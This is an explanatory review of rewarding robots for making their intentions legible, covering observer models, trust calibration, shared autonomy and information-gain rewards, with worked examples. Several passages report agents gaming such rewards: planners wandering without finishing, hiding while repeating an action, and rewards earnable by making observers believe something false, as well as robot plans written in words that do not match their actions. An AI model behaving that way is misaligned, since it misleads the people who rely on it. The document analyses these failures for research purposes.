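# Rewarding Robots for Being Understood: Information Gain, Human Comprehension and Trust

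## What it means for a robot to make its intentions clear

Human–robot interaction is the branch of robotics that deals with machines working near people. A standing problem is that people cannot see what a robot is about to do. Someone working beside a robot arm, or walking across the path of a delivery robot, sees only the present movement and has to guess the rest. Engineers can try to make the guess easier by adding a communication reward to the robot's objective, alongside the reward for doing its task. The communication reward rewards behaviour that lets an observer work out what the robot is trying to do. The observer may be a co-worker, a passer-by or the robot's own user.

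### Why people have to guess, and what a wrong guess costs

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) point out in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* that most robot motion is purely functional. An industrial arm moves to pack parts, and nobody has to interpret its movements. When two people clear a table together, each continually infers the other's goal from their movements so far and uses that goal to predict what they will do next. Psychologists call these action-to-goal and goal-to-action inference. If we see someone pour coffee beans into a grinder, we infer that they want coffee; if we know that they want coffee, we expect them to reach for the beans. People try to interpret robots in the same way, but robots may not move in ways that make these inferences reliable.

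A mismatch between a person's plan and a robot's often only wastes time. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) describes an online study in which 234 people divided the stops of a route-planning puzzle with a simulated robot. When the robot stuck to its original plan, people who had a different plan in mind had to adapt to it, and the pair finished significantly later than when the robot replanned around the person's choices. If a robot cannot adapt, the person must, and they can do that well only if they know the robot's plan.

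Near heavy machinery, misunderstanding a robot can lead to injury. Lee, Shin and Lim (2021), in *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, examined 369 accidents in which robots injured operators in Korea between 2009 and 2019. In 52% of them, the robot caught or crushed part of the worker's body. Another 36% were collisions, most of which the study links to workers approaching the robot carelessly or to the robot starting up suddenly. For the United States, *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identified 77 accidents in reports of severe injuries from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, mainly amputating fingers and fracturing heads and torsos. These figures don't show how many workers misjudged what the robot would do. A warning might help against a sudden start-up, but a worker who reaches into a running machine to clear a blockage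 may already know what it will do next.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation covers machines that operate with some autonomy and whose behaviour evolves by itself. Where relevant, manufacturers must adapt these machines to communicate their planned actions to operators "in a comprehensible manner", including what the machine is going to do and why. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to a document from the Northern Ireland Assembly. In July 2026 the European Union amended it to allow for further AI safety requirements but did not change this clause. The clause gives no measure of comprehensibility, which anyone training or testing a robot for it would need.

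### Intention, belief and trust

It is easy to run together a robot's intention, the observer's belief about that intention and the observer's trust in the robot.

A robot's intention is the goal it is pursuing or the action it will take next. The word does not imply that the robot has a mind. If a robot plans its movements explicitly, its software stores the goal as a position or an object, and an engineer can look it up. In shared autonomy, where the robot blends a person's commands with its own assistance, the intention includes the goal that the robot has inferred for its user. A robot in which one large neural network turns camera images into motor commands may not store a goal that an engineer can look up, and its intention is whatever the network is going to make it do.

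A person's belief about a robot can be wrong. Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*, describe this problem for robots that learn from people. What the teacher thinks the robot has learned can be very different from what it has actually learned. For example, a teacher shows a robot arm how to insert one leg of a chair. The arm is supposed to add the remaining legs by itself, but the teacher does not know whether it has learned to do so or will break them.

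Trust is also a state of mind, but it concerns whether to depend on the robot. Someone who has seen an arm drop two bottles can be certain it is reaching for a third and still move that bottle away. Someone else may let the arm clear the whole table without knowing which object it will pick up first.

### The cup and the bottle

To influence any of this through a reward, engineers have to quantify it. A reward function is a mathematical expression that scores what the robot does. Habibian and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose reward grows as its travel time shrinks. A policy is a rule that maps each state of the world to an action. A robot can learn a policy by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. It can also plan, using a model of the world to compute in advance the actions with the highest expected total reward. A reward that counts only travel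 time or successful grasps has no term for the observer, so it does not favour the clearer of two equally fast movements.

For example, a robot arm might start with its hand at (0,0) on a table, with a cup at (−1,4) and a bottle at (1,4). If one unit is ten centimetres, the objects are 20 centimetres apart and each is about 41 centimetres from the hand. The robot's goal is the bottle, but a person at the table knows only that the arm will fetch one of the two. A straight reach takes a while to show which one, because after the hand has moved ten centimetres forward, it is only 2.5 centimetres to the right of the centre line.

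The observer's belief is a probability distribution over the possible intentions, that is, one number for each of them, adding up to 1. Before the arm moves, an observer with no reason to favour either object gives 0.5 to the cup and 0.5 to the bottle. Bayes' rule then says how the belief should change on seeing a signal s, such as a bit of movement:

b′(g) = P(s | g) × b(g) / Σ (P(s | h) × b(h))

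Here b(g) is the old belief in goal g, and b′(g) is the new one. P(s | g) is the probability of seeing signal s if g is the goal. The sum runs over every possible goal h and makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the hand drifts slightly to the right. The observer would expect such a drift with probability 0.6 from an arm going for the bottle, and 0.2 from an arm going for the cup. The new belief in the bottle is

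(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.75.

How far the observer's belief moves depends on the starting belief and on the ratio of the two probabilities, here three to one. A wide swing to the right might be unusual for either goal, with probability 0.3 for the bottle and 0.03 for the cup, but it would raise the belief in the bottle to about 0.91. Dragan reports a robot arm that uses this effect by exaggerating its reach to the right to show that it is going for the right-hand object, and participants inferred its goal faster. An observer who has watched the arm fetch the cup all morning might start at 0.8 for the cup, in which case the slight drift raises the belief in the bottle only from 0.2 to about 0.43.

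A robot cannot directly observe what a person believes, so it uses an observer model, a computable approximation of how a person's belief changes on seeing the robot's behaviour. Dragan and Srinivasa's model assumes that people expect efficient movement and so consider less efficient paths less likely. It gives a score for legibility, which is how early and how surely an observer can infer the robot's true goal. Bayes' rule describes how an ideal reasoner updates beliefs, and only studies of people can show how closely a tired worker on a night shift resembles one.

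### Signals in movement and signals in words

The arm could also say "bottle". Researchers call speech, text, lights and displays explicit signals, and cues that people read from the behaviour itself implicit ones, but they define the distinction differently. *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications* (Campos and Adorno, 2024) collects the competing definitions. Some researchers call a signal explicit if it conveys information deliberately and implicit if it comes along with the behaviour. Others also require an explicit signal to be unambiguous. Campos and Adorno call a signal explicit if people can interpret it directly and implicit if they have to infer its meaning.

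That last definition suits robots best. An engineer who programs the arm to swing wide of the cup does so deliberately, so a definition based on purpose would make the swing explicit. But the observer still has to infer the goal from the shape of the movement, as with an ordinary reach, so it makes more sense to class the two together. Timing and gaze belong in the same class. Dragan notes that people read a robot's confidence from the timing of its motion. Campos and Adorno describe an experiment by Mutlu and colleagues in which people asked yes-or-no questions to find out which object a robot had picked. They needed fewer questions when a humanlike robot glanced at the object before answering.

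*CoRI* (2025), which develops a way for robots to communicate their intent in physical contact with people, includes an example of an explicit signal. Its baseline is a scripted sentence in which a robot about to touch someone names the part of the body it is moving towards. Such a sentence needs little interpretation, but it adds a communication step, whereas a movement cue can accompany the work the robot is already doing. However, people may first have to learn what a movement cue means, according to *SiSCo* (2024), a paper on generating visual signals for robots.

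A robot that communicates through several channels can also send conflicting signals. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) showed 210 people short videos of a four-legged robot at a crosswalk, turning, passing or starting to move, and asked what it would do next. Some clips contained no signal and some contained one. In others, expressive motion, lights, text and audio either agreed or conflicted. Participants rated their confidence and trust separately from making the prediction, so the study could distinguish whether they were correct, how certain they felt and how willing they were to depend on the robot.

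### Trust, reliance and calibrated trust

Research on trust in machines relies heavily on Lee and See's (2004) review, *Trust in automation*, which predates most of this robotics. It defines trust as an attitude, namely a person's expectation that an agent will help them achieve their goals in a situation where they are uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, such as switching the autopilot on or leaving the arm to work unwatched. The other much-cited definition, by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions. *Trust Us*, a paper that compares the two definitions, connects them through risk: people decide what they are willing to do by weighing their attitude towards the machine against the danger they perceive. In everyday terms, trust is a person's willingness to depend on the robot. Researchers can ask about that willingness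 in a questionnaire, but they can see reliance only by watching what the person does.

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the machine's capabilities and leads to misuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Distrust falls short of the capabilities and leads to disuse, as when operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Trust can also be too coarse to reflect differences between tasks. If the arm lifts bottles safely 95 times in 100 and cups only 60 times, trust based on its average performance would be too low for the bottles and too high for the cups. A person with well-calibrated trust would leave the arm alone with the bottles and keep a hand near the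 cups.

The same review sorts the grounds for trust into performance (what the machine does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A signal of intention mostly informs people about process. When a robot arm reaches in a way that makes the bottle its obvious target, a person watching learns nothing about how often it drops bottles, but may still trust it more because its movement was clear.

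In a more recent position paper, *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025) argue that people's trust in a robot should rest on understanding as well as being calibrated. They treat trustworthiness as a property of the robot and trust as a person's response, which also depends on the person's feelings and the setting. They argue that neither is a direct function of the other. Their aim is "justified trust", meaning confidence in a robot whose real capabilities meet people's expectations and which communicates enough for them to understand its behaviour. On this account, someone who trusts a robot arm to the right degree because a colleague recommended it has calibrated trust but not justified trust. Mazzola and colleagues expect that communicating intentions clearly will help turn blind trust into justified trust, but they have not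 tested this proposal experimentally. They also warn that explanations from language models can be both convincing and misleading.

### From a signal to sensible reliance

A communication reward therefore rests on a chain of assumptions:

behaviour or message → changed belief → better prediction → appropriate reliance

A robot fails to make its intention clear if its signal does not match that intention. This is a current problem for vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn images and an instruction into robot actions, sometimes after writing a plan in words. *Do What You Say* (2025) describes a gap between the written plan and the physical outcome of the actions that follow, and attributes most task failures to the part of the network that should carry out the plan. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) adds that written reasoning can improve a robot's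 performance without reflecting how it chooses its actions. A person who reads "I will pick up the bottle" from such a robot may therefore become confident in a false belief about what it will do.

An honest signal may still fail to change what an observer believes, because the observer may be looking elsewhere or may not know what a blue light means. Exaggerated movement also works only up to a point. In Dragan and Srinivasa's user studies, departing somewhat from the expected path helped convey the robot's goal, but departing too far confused people and lowered their confidence in what the robot was doing.

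A correct belief about the robot's goal also doesn't guarantee a good prediction of its movements. The person at the table may know that the arm is going for the bottle and still be surprised by when it starts, or by an elbow that swings out on the way. Experiments by Campos and Adorno suggest that a greater sense of understanding does not always change results. When they added implicit signals to explicit ones, people rated the artificial agent as more transparent, whether it was a character on a screen or a humanoid robot. However, the time people took to complete the task did not change significantly, and the number of errors changed only when the task was hard.

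Correctly predicting what a robot will do doesn't determine whether a person will rely on it. According to Lee and See, trust guides reliance but does not determine it, because people also consider their workload and their confidence in their own skill, and sometimes they have no time to engage a system they trust. Relying less on the robot can also be appropriate. For example, an observer who correctly predicts that the arm is about to knock over the cup should stop it.

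Dragan treats the separate reward for communication as provisional. In principle, a robot that correctly modelled how its actions affect people's beliefs, and how those beliefs affect what people do, would communicate whenever that served the task, without a separate reward. This takes a lot of computation, so designers add the reward by hand. They commonly base it on the change in belief that the observer model predicts, because the robot can calculate that while it plans. The arm can therefore earn the full reward for a clear reach towards the bottle even if the person beside it is looking at the door.

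## Rewarding motion that reveals the goal

Before it moves, a robot can compute which goal an observer would infer from each candidate path, and score paths higher if they point to its true goal. Much of the research on this builds on an observer model that Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) proposed in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*. Their model gives the probability of seeing a movement given each possible goal, which is needed to infer the goal from the movement using Bayes' rule.

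### An observer who expects efficient movement

Psychologists call the expectation of efficient movement the principle of rational action, and Dragan and Srinivasa cite evidence that it extends to robots. To use this idea, an engineer has to give each path a cost, a number that is higher for more wasteful paths. The simplest choice is the path's length. The model then assumes that a path's probability falls exponentially as its cost rises.

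The observer has seen only the start of the path, so the model also has to allow for how it might continue. In principle, the probability of this start given a goal is the share of all paths to that goal that begin this way. Nobody can add up infinitely many paths one by one, so Dragan and Srinivasa let the cheapest path stand in for all the others. What remains is the detour that the robot would be making if g were its goal:

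D(g) = cost of the path so far + cost of the best completion to g − cost of the direct route to g

The observer's belief in goal g is then

b′(g) = b(g) × exp(−D(g)) / Σ (b(h) × exp(−D(h)))

This is Bayes' rule with exp(−D(g)) in place of P(s | g). A goal is likely if the path so far, plus the shortest route from there to the goal, is barely longer than the direct route from the start.

The arm again starts at (0,0), with the cup at (−1,4), the bottle at (1,4) and equal starting beliefs. Halfway along the straight path to the bottle, the hand is at (0.5,2). This is no detour if the bottle is the goal, but if the cup is the goal, the hand has travelled 2.06 units and has 2.50 to go, for a total 0.44 longer than the direct route of 4.12. The observer's belief in the bottle is therefore 1 / (1 + exp(−0.44)), or about 0.61, which is only a little better than guessing.

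Now suppose the hand swings out through (1,2) on its way to the bottle. At that point, the detour is 0.11 units if the goal is the bottle and 0.94 if it is the cup, and the belief that the goal is the bottle is about 0.70. The whole path is 4.24 units long instead of 4.12, an increase of under 3%.

The cost of the path so far is the same whichever object the hand is reaching for, so it cancels out of the formula, and the modelled belief depends only on where the hand is now. The belief would be 0.70 at (1,2) even if the hand had first circled the table twice, though a real observer who saw that might suspect a fault.

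The result also depends on the unit of length. If the same straight reach is measured in centimetres instead of units of ten centimetres, and the formula is unchanged, the detour to the cup rises from 0.44 to 4.4 and the belief at the halfway point rises from 0.61 to 0.99. In units of ten centimetres, the belief is still only 0.88 when the hand arrives at the bottle. Later versions of the model therefore include a number that sets how sharply the observer distinguishes efficient paths from wasteful ones. This number has to come from data on people because it cannot be derived from geometry.

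### Legibility and predictability

To compare whole paths, Dragan and Srinivasa average the belief in the true goal over the movement and give more weight to its early moments:

legibility = Σ (f(t) × b_t(g*)) / Σ f(t), with f(t) = T − t

In this formula, g* is the true goal, b_t(g*) is the observer's belief in it at time t, and T is the duration of the movement. (The original uses integrals, which treat time as continuous.) The weight falls steadily to zero, because knowing the goal is of little use once the hand has arrived. Sampled at five evenly spaced moments, with the hand moving at constant speed, the two reaches compare as follows:

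| Belief in the bottle | Start | One quarter | Halfway | Three quarters | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight reach | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Reach through (1,2) | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.88 |

The weighted averages are 0.556 for the straight reach and 0.585 for the wide one. (The halfway value for the wide reach is slightly below 0.70 because half the time runs out just before the hand gets to (1,2).)

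A planner can use this score as a communication reward. Dragan and Srinivasa's planner starts from the most efficient path and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the score. In a scene like this one, the path bulges away from the wrong object. Animators have long exaggerated movements for the same reason, but the planner's exaggeration follows from the formula rather than from a programmed rule to exaggerate.

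The best path swings wider when the objects are closer together. If three objects stand in a row and the robot is reaching for the middle one, the straight path is also the most legible, since a swing to either side would suggest a neighbour. The planner may move the hand closer to an obstacle than people would expect if passing on that side makes it clearer which of two goals the robot is reaching for.

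Predictability is a different property, which measures how closely a movement matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. Dragan and Srinivasa score it as exp(−cost), so the most efficient path is always the most predictable. By this measure, the reach through (1,2) scores 0.89 times as much as the straight one. They illustrate the difference between legibility and predictability with handwriting. People take care to write legibly for others, but a friend who opened their diary would expect their usual scrawl.

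Dragan and Srinivasa tested whether legibility and predictability differ for real observers. They showed 432 people recruited online videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reaching towards one of two objects. Some participants drew the path they expected and then rated how well the video matched it. Others stopped the video as soon as they knew the goal. On a score that combined speed with correctness, the legible paths averaged 6.75 and the predictable ones 5.73. Guessing at random moments would have scored about 2.5. The effect was statistically significant but small.

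The predictable path also matched expectations better for the dot and the human, but not for HERB. The researchers asked five more people what they expected HERB to do, and each described a different path. One thought its big hand would knock over the other object unless it came in from the side. Another expected it to move one joint at a time. The planner's cost function favoured smooth, direct paths, but these observers expected other ones. A legibility score has the same problem because it uses the same cost function to predict what people will infer.

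### Learning the observer model from data

Researchers have since written many other scoring formulas. Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, implemented ten of them from six papers. Several reuse Dragan's belief formula with different weights. Others leave out the belief and measure how close the hand is to the right object, or how much closer it is to that object than to the others. One depends on whether a real person guessed the goal correctly and how long they took.

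Researchers who propose a formula usually generate a path with it and show that people read this path better than one from a rival method. Comparing ten formulas in pairs would take 45 such experiments. Wallkotter and colleagues fixed a set of handmade paths in advance, stopped each video partway and asked people to guess the goal. The share of correct guesses measures the path's legibility, and any formula can be judged by how well its scores agree with the guesses. This test is fairer because it includes paths that a formula's own planner would never produce. The guesses depended on how much of the movement people had seen and on the viewing angle.

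Guesses like these could also train an observer model directly. *SLOT-V* (Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano, 2022) uses a small neural network that takes a hand position, measured relative to an object, and outputs a score for how strongly that position suggests the object. The system adds up each object's scores along the path and converts the totals into probabilities. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities match the proportions in which people chose each object. Because the network scores each object separately, it also works in scenes with more or fewer objects than the training scenes had.

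In the experiments, though, Wallkötter and colleagues trained SLOT-V on 100,000 simulated arm movements scored by four existing formulas, rather than on people's guesses, to see whether it could imitate the formulas. It mostly could. For Dragan's formula, accuracy was 94% on the training data, 90% with objects in new positions and 92% with new numbers of objects. The network is therefore flexible enough to represent formulas that engineers have written by hand, but the experiments don't show whether it would predict people better than those formulas do. Training it on people's guesses would be difficult because SLOT-V needed about 10,000 different examples to reach 80% accuracy, which Wallkötter and colleagues consider too many to label by hand.

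### What the observer can see

Dragan's original model also assumes that the observer knows exactly where the hand is. But someone sitting beside the robot sees the table from a low angle and judges depth poorly. In *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa (2016) therefore project the path and the objects onto the flat image that the observer sees, and compute the costs there.

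This can change the best path completely. To an observer at table height who looks along the line from the cup to the bottle, the two objects coincide, so a swing to the right is invisible and the modelled belief stays at 0.5 throughout. From slightly higher up, the object further away appears higher in the image, so the planner exaggerates upwards instead of sideways. Someone looking down from above would find this path less legible than the original.

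The planner needs a further change to handle objects that block the observer's view. While the hand is hidden, its exact movements cannot affect what the observer believes, so the new planner moves it straight there and exaggerates only where the observer can see it. In an online test with 94 usable responses, a dot passed behind a screen with a small window. The new planner steered the dot through the window, while the old one missed it, and people guessed the dot's goal significantly better with the new planner.

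Nikolaidis and colleagues then tried the viewpoint model on a simulated robot arm seen from the side and at an angle. Participants identified the goal correctly 44% of the time, compared with 20% for paths that ignored the viewpoint. If there were two bottles to choose from, as in the paper's illustrations, guessing would give 50%, so the old paths seem to have misled participants, and the new ones still did not make the goal clear. The researchers suggest that the arm's movement may not be enough from some angles, and that the robot should also use its head and torso. Because the model is specific to one viewpoint, a planner can also make a path clear to one observer and obscure to another, which is the subject of *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026).

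### Which intention to reveal

A robot arm at a table usually needs to reveal which object it will pick up. It is less obvious what a robot should reveal to people it meets in a corridor. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, argue that a pedestrian needs to know only which side the robot will pass on, not its final destination.

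Their observer model divides every cost by λ, a number that represents the observer's inattention. Doubling λ in the cup-and-bottle example would lower the observer's belief that the bottle is the goal from 0.61 to 0.55 at (0.5,2), and from 0.70 to 0.60 at (1,2). For a completely inattentive observer, the belief would stay at 0.5.

In the first of two experiments, 45 people walked back and forth along a 5.8-metre corridor while a wheeled robot came towards them. Each person met five versions of the robot's controller. One version rewarded legible movement, meaning movement that reveals the robot's destination. A path to one end of a corridor is hard to mistake for a path to the other, so legible movement was the same as predictable movement, and the robot drove along the middle. People complained that it ignored them. They rated its competence 4.62 out of 9, no better than the 5.05 they gave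 a version with no communication reward.

Two other versions signalled a passing side and adapted their choice to the person. They scored 5.66 and 5.75 for competence, and people walked more smoothly around them. Some of this advantage may have come from the robot getting out of the way rather than from its signalling. A version that picked a side at random and kept to it allows a cleaner comparison, because it did not adapt to the person. People also walked more smoothly around it than around the robot with no communication reward, but they rated it no more competent.

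The five versions also did not differ significantly in people's ratings of how quickly and accurately they could tell where the robot was going. Nobody had to predict which side the robot would pass on, so the experiment did not directly measure whether people understood it. In the second experiment, also with 45 people, legible movement still helped distracted pedestrians walk smoothly, though their ratings did not consistently reflect this.

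### When the planner has no reason to finish

Many robot tasks require a series of decisions with uncertain outcomes. Engineers often model them as Markov decision processes, which specify the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability of each outcome and a reward. In an observer-aware Markov decision process, which Miura and Zilberstein introduced in 2021, the reward can also depend on an observer's belief. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) extends this model to observers who see only part of what the robot does.

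Their legibility reward penalizes the robot at every step for the distance between the observer's belief and the ideal belief, which gives the true goal a probability of 1. With two possible goals, the straight-line distance is 0.55 when the observer gives the true goal a probability of 0.61, and 0.014 when they give it 0.99. The penalties stop when the robot reaches its goal.

This was not enough to make the robot finish its task, because once the observer is nearly convinced, each further step adds almost no penalty. If the penalties were 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on, halving each time, their total would never exceed 0.2, however long the robot wandered. In one test maze, the penalties became so small that the planning algorithm had trouble finding a policy that reached the goal.

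Lepers and colleagues therefore added a task cost of 0.01 for each move and 1 for hitting a wall. They proved that if every step costs at least some fixed amount, and future costs count as much as present ones, a policy that may never finish has an infinite expected cost. They also found that, without the extra cost, an agent rewarded for predictability could stay out of sight and repeat the action "down" indefinitely. The modelled observer kept predicting this action correctly while believing that the agent was somewhere else.

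Even with the step penalty, some of the behaviour looks odd. In a maze where the observer could see only one row of cells, an agent heading for the left-hand goal went to the leftmost visible cell and returned to it several times. Each visit strengthened the observer's modelled belief that the agent was heading for that goal. These visits incurred a smaller total penalty than leaving the observer uncertain at every step of a long hidden path. In a smaller maze, where the rest of the path was short, the agent went straight on. When the observer had only a 50% chance of noticing the agent in a visible cell, the agent took a longer route with more visible cells.

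All of these results come from simulated mazes with a modelled observer. A person watching a robot pace up and down at the left end of a corridor might not conclude that it was about to go left. The trade-off also appears in work on planning whole sequences of actions. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) credits MacNally and colleagues with the point that an agent can keep increasing legibility by accepting less efficient plans, so designers nearly always have to balance legibility against efficiency.

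### Diffusion models with adjustable legibility

Recent systems generate legible movements with diffusion models, the kind of neural network behind many image generators. The model starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a plausible path remains. It learns from examples which paths are plausible, so engineers can control the style of its movements by labelling the examples.

Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, gave a diffusion model a legibility setting that ranges from −1 (as ambiguous as possible) to 1 (as legible as possible). They generated many curved paths to each target, scored them with an observer model and trained the diffusion model to produce a path for any setting. A separate network turns the path into robot movements.

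Their observer model is simpler than Dragan's. It leaves out efficiency and treats the hand's position as following a bell curve centred on its goal, so the hand is more likely to be near the goal than far from it. With a spread of ten centimetres, the probability that the bottle is the goal is 0.73 at (0.5,2) and 0.88 at (1,2), compared with 0.61 and 0.70 under the path-length model. Each path's score is the sum of the negative logarithm of this probability at each position, with greater weight on early positions.

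The dial specifies only how legible a path should be relative to the training paths for the same target. A setting of 0.5 means more legible than about three quarters of them, and does not correspond to any particular belief. In simulations with two blocks, the robot always reached its target, and its score changed smoothly with the dial. At the top setting it roughly matched Legibility Diffuser, an earlier diffusion method that always aims for the most legible path. No people watched the movements, so the smooth change has been shown only in the formula's score. Shi and colleagues plan to test it with human participants.

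Exaggerated motion wastes time if the robot's goal is already obvious. Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, use the layout of the scene to decide when the robot should exaggerate. Their program draws an ellipse around the area between the robot and its target. If another object lies inside the ellipse, a small add-on network steers the diffusion model towards legible paths. Otherwise, a different add-on steers it towards efficient ones. They trained the two add-ons on the most legible fifth and the most efficient fifth of the demonstrations, without retraining the main network.

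In ambiguous scenes with a simulated arm, the new method scored 0.70 for legibility and 0.43 for efficiency, compared with 0.89 and 0.13 for Legibility Diffuser. In scenes where the target was clear, its efficiency rose to 0.80, while Legibility Diffuser's reached only 0.31. The efficiency gains are substantial, but the legibility score measures only distance from the wrong object, so a hand that moves away from the cup scores well even if it doesn't seem to be reaching for the bottle. Jacquet Crétides and colleagues also ran the method on a real arm, but they didn't ask observers how they interpreted its motion.

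### Showing users what the robot thinks they want

In shared autonomy, the goal a robot reveals is the one it has inferred for its user, who may be steering the arm with a joystick because of a motor impairment. If two objects lie in nearly the same direction, efficient help looks the same for both, so the user can't tell which one the robot has inferred. The user may then keep steering needlessly when the robot has the right goal, or notice that it has the wrong one only when the arm veers off. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) use legible movement to show the user which goal the robot has inferred.

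The robot has to respond to the joystick 30 times a second, so it cannot plan a whole path in advance. Liu and colleagues instead score each small action by comparing two probabilities:

L(a) = log π(a | g*) − log max π(a | g)

Here g* is the goal the robot has inferred, and the maximum runs over all other goals. π(a | g) is the probability that a user who wanted g would make the movement a. It is higher for movements that make more progress towards g with less effort. A score of zero means the movement fits a competing goal just as well, and a negative score means it fits one better.

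Suppose the robot has inferred that the user wants the bottle, and the hand starts between the cup and the bottle. Moving one centimetre straight towards the bottle also brings the hand 0.88 centimetres closer to the cup, a difference of 0.12. Moving one centimetre diagonally to the right brings it 0.85 centimetres closer to the bottle and 0.51 closer to the cup, a difference of 0.34. The log ratio is proportional to this difference, so the diagonal movement scores almost three times as high, though it makes about 15% less progress towards the bottle.

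To choose an action, the robot considers a range of directions around the direct one and picks the action with the highest value of

λ × L(a) + Q(a)

where Q(a) is higher the closer the action brings the hand to the inferred goal. The weight λ sets how much legibility counts. (It is unrelated to the λ for inattention in the corridor study.) At λ = 0, the system is ordinary shared autonomy.

The robot also varies how much control it takes. In the experiments, the user's command made up 60% of the combined movement by default. This share fell to as little as 20% as the robot became more confident of the goal and the hand got closer to it. At a confidence of 0.8 and a remaining distance of 45% of the workspace, the split would be 50–50. If the user let go of the joystick, the robot took over completely.

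Twenty people tried the system in a simulation, steering a disc towards one of two targets that were close together on the far side of the screen. Each person completed five trials at each of three legibility weights. Halfway through each trial, the program paused and participants said whether they thought the robot had understood their intention and which target it had inferred. The second answer tests comprehension because it can be compared with the robot's recorded inference.

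| Legibility weight λ | Named the inferred target correctly | Said the robot had understood them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54% of trials | 38% |
| 5 | 96% | 96% |
| 10 | 99% | 99% |

With ordinary assistance, people were barely better than chance at telling what the robot had inferred. A moderate weight on legibility made the inference almost always clear, and doubling the weight added little. Effort, measured as the average size of the joystick commands, fell by 47% with legible assistance. Ratings of how intuitive the robot was rose from 3.9 out of 10 with ordinary assistance to 6.7 at the moderate weight and 8.4 at the doubled weight. Ratings of collaboration rose from 4.3 to 7.0 at the moderate weight but no further at the doubled weight, which some participants found made the robot too assertive.

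The near-perfect comprehension scores show that participants could recognise when the robot had inferred their target correctly, but they are weaker evidence that participants would have noticed a mistake. Participants knew which target they wanted, so whenever the robot was right, anyone who assumed it had understood them would have answered correctly. The study does not report how often the robot inferred the wrong target.

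Liu and colleagues then tested a real arm with 15 people, who steered it towards one of two boxes eight centimetres apart. Each person completed five trials with ordinary assistance and five with legible assistance. With legible assistance, effort fell by 27%, but the average trial took 12% longer, 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9. If effort was again an average over time, multiplying it by the average trial length shows that total steering fell by only roughly 18%.

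Ratings of intuitiveness rose from 5.1 to 8.3 and ratings of collaboration from 5.3 to 8.2. However, the researchers did not ask participants which box they thought the robot had inferred, because stopping the arm mid-movement would have disrupted the task and raised safety risks. They interpret the drop in effort as a sign that people recognised a correct inference and handed over control. The simulation makes this plausible, but people might also steer less because the arm is moving decisively.

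Neither experiment tested cases where the robot is confident and wrong. Clear movement towards the wrong box could help the user notice the mistake sooner. But the robot takes more control when it is confident, so the user would have less control to correct it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that when the robot has a high share of control, legible assistance could make a mistaken inference harder to ignore. They also tested only two targets at a time, and on a crowded table a movement away from one object may well point towards another.

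## Rewarding information gain

A legibility score applies to movement towards a goal. Robots also talk, send pictures and carry things with people, so a general communication reward needs a measure that works for any kind of signal. Engineers reward information gain, a measure from information theory of how much a message or movement changes or sharpens the observer's belief. Researchers calculate it with several formulas, and under most of them a robot can earn the reward by convincing the observer of something false.

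### Measuring a change in belief

The entropy of a belief measures how uncertain it is:

H(b) = −Σ b(g) × log₂ b(g)

The sum runs over all possible goals, and entropy is measured in bits. An observer who assigns a probability of 0.5 each to the cup and the bottle has an entropy of 1 bit, the same as a fair coin toss. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.47 bits, and if the observer is certain, it is zero. Entropy reduction is the old entropy minus the new one, so an arm that raises the observer's probability for the bottle from 0.5 to 0.9 earns 0.53 bits.

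The formula does not include the robot's true goal. If the arm is reaching for the bottle but its movement leaves the observer 90% sure that it is reaching for the cup, entropy also falls by 0.53 bits and the robot earns the same reward.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the new belief b′ has moved from the old belief b:

D(b′ ‖ b) = Σ b′(g) × log₂ (b′(g) / b(g))

The divergence is zero if the belief stays the same and positive otherwise, so it reflects changes that entropy reduction does not. If an observer switches from 90% for the cup to 90% for the bottle, the entropy reduction is zero because the observer is as uncertain as before, but the divergence is 2.54 bits. The reward for such a switch is the same whether the observer moves toward the correct object or away from it.

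The log score does depend on the truth, because it is log₂ b(g*), the logarithm of the probability that the observer gives to the true goal g*. It is 0 if the observer is certain and right, −1 if that probability is 50%, and −3.32 if it is 10%. Confident mistakes score lowest, because the logarithm falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. In the table, the robot's goal is the bottle, and each row shows the robot's reward for a change in the observer's belief.

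| Belief in the bottle | Entropy reduction | Divergence | Change in log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% → 90% | +0.53 | 0.53 | +0.85 |
| 50% → 10% | +0.53 | 0.53 | −2.32 |
| 10% → 50% | −0.53 | 0.74 | +2.32 |
| 10% → 90% | 0 | 2.54 | +3.17 |
| 50% → 90% → 50% → 90% | +0.53 | 1.80 | +0.85 |

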